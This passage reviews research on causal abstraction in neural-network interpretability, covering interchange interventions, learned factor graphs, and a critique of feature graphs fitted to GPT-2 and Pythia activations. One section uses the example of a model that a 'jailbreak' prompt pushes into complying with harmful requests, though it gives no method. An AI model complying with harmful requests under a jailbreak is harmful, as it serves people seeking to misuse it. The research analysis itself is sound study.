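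Linear maps are the usual choice, and there is some evidence for them. When Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks do store some variables non-linearly. One kind, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, encodes each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Linearity is therefore an assumption that could be false for a particular network.

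Another restriction is that the map must work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names not seen in training, the IIA was low, probably because the map had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that questions about implementation are best explored together with generalisation and prediction. Testing on new cases seems the better criterion because researchers don't have to decide beforehand how networks store information. However, the new cases must differ substantially from the old ones, since Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps generalised to new inputs of a familiar kind even with random networks. A researcher could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and treat a high IIA there as a warning.

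Work in 2026 has refined these restrictions, which are still needed. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable a separate part of the network, penalising maps that hide a causal influence, and changing several variables at once. It concedes that a sufficiently complicated map could still pass the tests.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) determine how much a map can safely vary when each concept in the graph depends on its own block of coordinates. They prove that any reversible change within a block, even a non-linear one, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks. Reordering the coordinates also preserves them, provided one keeps track of which block each coordinate belongs to. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

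In their example of a harmful change, two blocks each have a single binary coordinate, x₁ and x₂. The change replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and keeps x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying x₂ into y₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Recovering x₁ also requires both y₁ and x₂.

If researchers could establish the blocks independently, they would rule out the kind of map that defeats the interchange test, because that map mixes information from the whole layer. But the theorem assumes the blocks and the graph are already known. Zaghw and colleagues' only experiment used artificial data with two blocks. They discarded six autoencoders that reconstructed the data poorly, then transferred edits from one autoencoder to four others, and the transfer errors were small.

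In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without proposing a causal graph for it. This helps when a task is too complicated for anyone to guess the algorithm. They copy one model and alter the parts of the copy that seem irrelevant to the task, then check whether the original's internal representations are more similar to the copy's or to the other model's. If neither is consistently more similar over many such comparisons, they conclude that the two models use the same algorithm.

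They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, some by sorting the list and others by counting its entries. The score, which is 1 when two models are indistinguishable, averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks and 0.43 among different sorting methods. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, it was higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families (0.73 and 0.92) than between them (0.13), which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. The method still depends on some of the same assumptions, because it measures similarity with linear maps and requires knowing which parts of the model are irrelevant.

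### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

A high IIA is evidence about interventions, but people often want to draw other kinds of conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, whose position paper on generalisation came up earlier, sort claims about networks using Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a "jailbreak" prompt gets it to comply.

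| Level | Question | What a "yes" supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | They affect refusal under the tested conditions | They are the only mechanism, or they will work on new jailbreaks |
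| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. In the sum example, a probe that reads a + b from a layer shows only an association, because the network may never use that information. A successful set of swaps shows that changing the neurons changes the output as predicted, on average over the inputs tested.

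If swapping a component changes the output, the component is sufficient to change it, but it may not be necessary, because the network may have other routes to the same answer. Researchers can test for both by restoring the component's normal activations in a run that otherwise fails, and by disrupting the component in a run that otherwise succeeds. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues regard this as a practical step towards showing necessity, which they class as a counterfactual claim about a particular input.

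They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a specific edit to a network's activations, since one can rerun the same prompt with only that edit and observe the result. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts, because to ask what the model would have done if it had considered a request harmful, one must first decide what else about the request should have stayed the same.

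Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, for instance by saying after an intervention experiment that a component "encodes" a concept or that a set of components is "the circuit". The researchers attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. The count comes from a pilot study and depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

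How precisely researchers need to identify the variables depends on their purpose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right block of coordinates for a concept, while editing a model's knowledge requires the individual coordinates. A graph whose nodes are whole blocks could therefore be enough to steer a model's answers about Paris towards Asia, but too coarse to correct a single fact about the city.

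## Learning a causal graph from activations

Interchange interventions can only test a graph that someone has already proposed. People can guess how a network might add three numbers, but nobody knows the steps a network takes to predict a protein's shape. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) therefore tries to learn both the variables and the arrows from a network's neuron activations.

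### Factors between neurons

Saulus and colleagues' method assumes that neurons influence later neurons only through a small number of hidden variables, called factors. *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (Lopez, Hütter and colleagues, 2022) introduced graphs of this kind, called factor DAGs, to study genes. Genes often act in groups, so many share the same causes and effects, and Saulus and colleagues expect the same of neurons.

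Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 are in one layer and neurons 4, 5 and 6 are in the next. Neurons 1 and 2 feed a factor E, which feeds neurons 4 and 5. Neurons 2 and 3 feed a factor T, which feeds neurons 5 and 6. Two matrices record these arrows. Q has a 1 where a neuron feeds a factor, and R has a 1 where a factor feeds a neuron:

| Matrix | Neuron | E | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
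| Q | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving out the factors gives the adjacency matrix A of the neurons:

| From \ to | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In symbols, A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ, where ⋄ is the Boolean matrix product. An entry of A is 1 if at least one factor connects the two neurons. Both factors connect neuron 2 to neuron 5, but that entry is still 1. The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, which is two here.

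Using factors saves few arrows in a graph this small, but it can save many in a large one. Lopez and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 genes in melanoma cells, using experiments that disabled or altered 249 genes. Their best model for one group of cells represented 196,303 arrows between genes with about 6,200 arrows to and from 20 factors, an average of 194 incoming and 116 outgoing arrows per factor. The method also predicted the effects of interventions it hadn't been trained on better than the alternatives they tried.

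Limiting the number of factors also rules out many incorrect graphs. If we delete the arrow from neuron 2 to neuron 5, two factors can no longer reproduce the graph. Lopez and colleagues proved that in large random factor graphs, adding or removing one arrow almost always raises the Boolean rank. The method's search therefore usually excludes graphs with a few random errors.

### Why anchors make the split unique

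Even if the arrows between neurons are known, there may be several ways to divide them among factors. The damaged graph, without the arrow from 2 to 5, needs three factors. There could be one factor for each earlier neuron, which feeds two later neurons, or one for each later neuron, which takes input from two earlier neurons. Both versions produce the same arrows between neurons, but their factors mean different things.

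Saulus and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that every factor has an in-anchor and an out-anchor. An in-anchor is a neuron that feeds that factor and no other, and an out-anchor is a neuron that receives input from that factor and no other. In the original example, neurons 1 and 4 are the anchors of E, and neurons 3 and 6 are the anchors of T. In the damaged graph, neither version has both kinds of anchor.

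We can use the anchors to read the factors directly from A. Neuron 1 affects later neurons only through E, so its row (1, 1, 0) lists the neurons that E feeds. Neuron 4 receives input only from E, so its column, also (1, 1, 0), lists the neurons that feed E. Likewise, neuron 3's row lists the neurons that T feeds, and neuron 6's column lists the neurons that feed T.

We can find the anchors from A itself. The row for neuron 2, (1, 1, 1), contains all the 1s of the row for neuron 1 and one more, because neuron 2 also feeds T. Any neuron that feeds several factors has a row that strictly contains an anchor's row. The in-anchors are therefore the neurons whose rows contain no smaller nonzero row, and applying the same rule to columns gives the out-anchors. Row 1 and column 4 belong to the same factor because A has a 1 where they meet, while row 1 and column 6 meet at a 0. Saulus and colleagues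 proved that the split is unique, apart from the order of the factors, whenever every factor has both kinds of anchor.

The assumption allows polysemantic neurons, such as neuron 2, which can feed both factors. But every factor needs at least two neurons that feed no other factor, and under heavy superposition there might be none.

Anchors determine the arrows but not the values of the factors. For example, one could replace a factor's value z with z³ and have the later neurons undo the cube. If the rules leading into the factors, or those leading out of them, are linear, each factor's value is unique up to scale and shift. If the rules on both sides are nonlinear, any reversible change of a factor's values is possible.

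### Fitting the factors to data

In practice, nobody knows A, so the method learns the factors and arrows together. For each pair of neuron and factor, it learns the probabilities that the neuron feeds the factor, receives input from it, or is unconnected to it. It also learns a rule that computes each factor from the neurons that feed it, and another that predicts each neuron from its factors. Training makes these predictions as accurate as possible under three constraints.

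One constraint limits the number of arrows, and another requires anchors. If neuron 1 feeds E with probability 0.9 and T with probability 0.1, it contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 to the number of in-anchors for E. Each factor's in-anchor total must reach 0.99, and so must its out-anchor total.

The remaining constraint makes the arrows follow the order of the layers. Every neuron that feeds a factor must be in an earlier layer than every neuron the factor feeds. For each factor and each layer, the method multiplies the probability that the factor reads from that layer by the probability that it feeds the same layer or an earlier one. It then pushes the sum of these products towards zero. This rules out loops, as well as arrows between neurons in the same layer, which can't affect each other.

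If neurons interact only through the factors, the factors form a causal abstraction of the network. For example, setting neuron 2 to a fixed value corresponds to changing the rules for E and T so that they use that value. Saulus and colleagues proved that the altered factor graph gives the same values as changing the neuron and then computing the factors.

### Recovering known factors

They first tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight known factors. For each graph they trained 60 or more models with different settings and, among those that met the constraints, kept the one that best predicted new data. In the 13 settings where at least one of the two sets of rules was linear, the average correlation between true and learned factors was 0.83.

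The disentanglement scores are good but well short of perfect, and zero is the wrong baseline because randomly mixed factors also score well above it. In six of the settings, the average score was 0.81, and it fell only to 0.62 when Saulus and colleagues mixed the learned factors with a random rotation. The remaining errors seem to arise partly because the learned factors mix the true ones. In the simplest setting, with 16 variables and three factors, a linear model could recover the true factors perfectly from the learned ones, but the disentanglement score was only 0.76.

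With nonlinear rules on both sides, the correlation fell to about 0.63, as expected from the theory. The randomized dependence coefficient, which also captures nonlinear relationships, was 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. These scores compare the factors' values, and the paper doesn't report how many of the learned arrows were correct.

### Divisibility by six

Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to determine whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and reached almost perfect accuracy. A person might check whether the number is divisible by 2 and by 3, so the networks could plausibly use those two variables too.

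The researchers learned three factors from data that included 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 runs in which they had overwritten one neuron with its value from another input. They then compared the factors with relevant concepts and with controls, such as divisibility by 7. The average nonlinear match was 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the controls.

| Concept | Nonlinear match | Linear correlation |
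|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The separate results are more informative than the 0.72. A figure that high is hard to explain from them, since the matches for 2, 3 and 6 average only 0.58.

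The method clearly found a factor for divisibility by 2. The reported match of 0.32 for divisibility by 3 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because divisibility by 3 has a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 6, the answer the network has to give. A factor that contained information only about the answer, and matched it at 0.55, would match divisibility by 3 at about 0.55 × 0.63 = 0.35. The reported 0.32 is no higher, so it doesn't show that the network has a separate variable for 3. Saulus and colleagues point out that a poor match could also mean the network uses a different method from the one people expect.

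The learned arrows are more likely to describe the network's computation than arrows fitted only to ordinary activations, because the data include real interventions on neurons and the arrows respect the order of the layers. But these networks already have a known graph, in which every hidden neuron has an arrow to all 32 neurons in the next hidden layer. Three factors with one number each can't represent all the information that 32 neurons pass on, so the learned graph is an approximation, and the theorems, which assume that the factors really exist, don't strictly apply.

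Nobody has yet changed a learned factor and checked whether the network's output changes accordingly. An interchange intervention could test this by running the network on 9, replacing the values of the neurons that feed the "divisible by 2" factor with their values from an even number, and checking whether the output changes to "divisible by 6".

The method also requires the number of factors as an input. The theory assumes this number is correct, and Saulus and colleagues leave open what happens when it is wrong. They tried only two and three factors for the divisibility networks. Their largest system had 128 variables, so applying the method to a language model would require much more efficient training.

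### Features that predict later features

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) works at a larger scale by assuming that all relationships are linear. The nodes are features of a language model's activations, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, but the method learns the features and the arrows between them together.

For each token t, the activations are a linear combination of the feature values z_t. These values depend on the features of earlier tokens and on other features of the same token:

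z_t = B₁z_(t−1) + B₂z_(t−2) + … + Mz_t + ε_t

The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on contain the delayed effects, M contains the same-token effects, and ε is the part of the feature values that neither explains. Suppose an "appeals" feature had the value 2 three tokens ago and affects an "affirmed" feature with weight 0.8. A "judgment" feature has the value 1 on the current token and affects "affirmed" with weight 0.2. The predicted value for "affirmed" is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. If the real value is 2.0, ε is 0.2.

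Training reconstructs the activations while penalising the absolute size of ε and of every weight in B and M. Like the dates in the example of colour and size, earlier tokens help to identify the features because they change the distribution of the current features. Song and colleagues showed that the features are unique up to order and scale if the noise terms are independent, the past changes the distributions in enough ways, and the graph is sparse enough that no feature has a neighbour linked to all the feature's other neighbours. The arrows are also identifiable if linked features on the same token have different parents on earlier tokens.

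On artificial data that fit these assumptions, the method recovered up to 1,024 features with an MCC of about 0.9. A nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 features. The first method was then trained on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens of text, mostly with 3,072 features and delays of up to 20 tokens.

To test the graph's arrows, they chose pairs of features for known patterns, such as "APPEALS" coming before "AFFIRMED" in legal texts. They scored each pair by dividing the weight between its two features by the standard deviation of all the weights. For comparison, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and fitted a regression to its features.

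| Text | Song and colleagues' method | Autoencoder and regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML files | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Emails | 2.66 | 0.74 |

The method makes the expected relationships stand out, but the score exaggerates its advantage if the regression had no similar penalty on its weights. A weight of 0.5 scores 1 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but it scores 20 if a penalty shrinks the other weights until the standard deviation is 0.025.

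Many of the other arrows are plausible. Features for nationalities, such as "Japanese", lead to features for the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81. One same-token arrow goes from months to full dates, but its weight is just 0.02. Some nodes are less convincing. Depending on the example, feature 2592 stands for a court's location, a legal decision, "research", "magazine" or "module", so an arrow to it has no single meaning.

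### Arrows within one layer

All of these arrows connect features in the same layer, which makes them hard to interpret as steps in the model's computation. Two features read from the same activation vector can't affect each other, so the weights in M can't be direct effects inside the network.

The delayed arrows have the same problem. Attention carries information to later tokens only in later layers. If the text is fixed, changing the "appeals" feature in layer 6 can't change the "affirmed" feature in layer 6 on any later token. It could do so only while the model is generating text, by changing a word that the model then reads back, but Song and colleagues fitted their graph to existing text.

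The two features are related because they depend on the same text and the same earlier layers. Judges write "appeals" before "affirmed" regardless of any language model, so much of the graph may describe the data rather than the model. The graph may still be useful as a list of hypotheses. If "appeals" predicts "affirmed", one could look for a feature in an earlier layer that carries this information forward, and then ablate it.

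Xiangchen Song, the study's first author, similarly recommends checking first that the features are stable between training runs, then learning the structure, and finally testing it with interventions (Song, 2026, *Understanding Language Models 2*). He would not treat the examples from Pythia as a complete mechanistic explanation.

### A graph fitted to reasoning questions

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that their graphs identify the features with the most causal influence during reasoning. They used GPT-2 Medium and 300 questions each from ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA.

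For every question, they averaged the activations in layer 12 over all the tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, 13 of them active at a time. They kept the 64 features that were active most often and looked for a matrix of weights W that predicts each feature from the others:

C ≈ CW

C has a row for each question and a column for each feature. Training penalises large weights and also adds the penalty

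h(W) = trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − 64

Here W ∘ W contains the squares of the weights. The trace adds up the strength of all paths from a feature back to itself, so h is zero when there are no loops. Two features joined by arrows of weight 1 in both directions would add 1.09 to h. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

Like the same-token arrows in Song and colleagues' model, these arrows can't represent direct effects, because all the features come from one layer. Averaging over the tokens also removes their order, so the graph can't show steps of reasoning.

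Even the directions of the arrows are doubtful, because the total squared error is lower when an arrow points towards the feature that varies more. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5. Predicting the second from the first leaves a total squared error of 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, while predicting the first from the second leaves 4 + 1 × 0.75 = 4.75. Multiplying the first feature by 4 would reverse the preferred direction. With equal variances, both directions fit equally well.

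Meherab and colleagues test their graphs with a "causal fidelity score". They pick features with many outgoing arrows, set each to zero, and measure the average change in the features it points to. They divide this by the change for a randomly chosen feature, cap the ratio at 10, and average over 20 pairs. Their graphs scored 5.65 on average. Choosing features by how much they varied instead gave 3.38, choosing by activation gave 2.48, and choosing at random gave 1.03.

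But the test calculates the changes from CW, the fitted model, without running GPT-2 with a feature removed. If a feature has the value 2 and an arrow of weight 0.4, setting it to zero changes the prediction for the feature the arrow points to by 0.8, whatever GPT-2 would do. The score therefore measures a property of the fitted weights, and a graph with no causal meaning could score just as well.

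The score can also be high for a trivial reason. Many random features have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches the cap. Suppose half the random features are like this and the others have the same effect as the chosen ones. The score would be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Meherab and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound because of the cap, but they agree that it would be cleaner to compare only with random features that have outgoing arrows.

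They also found near-zero prompt lengths for LogiQA, because the text of its problems is stored in a separate field. If GPT-2 received only these prompts, the LogiQA graph is based on almost no text. Yet it had the highest score, and they describe its chain-like shape as consistent with sequential deduction.

A real test of causation would remove a feature from GPT-2's activations in layer 12, run the remaining layers, and measure what changes. The graph's arrows would then have to point to features in later layers, and those layers would need their own sparse autoencoders.
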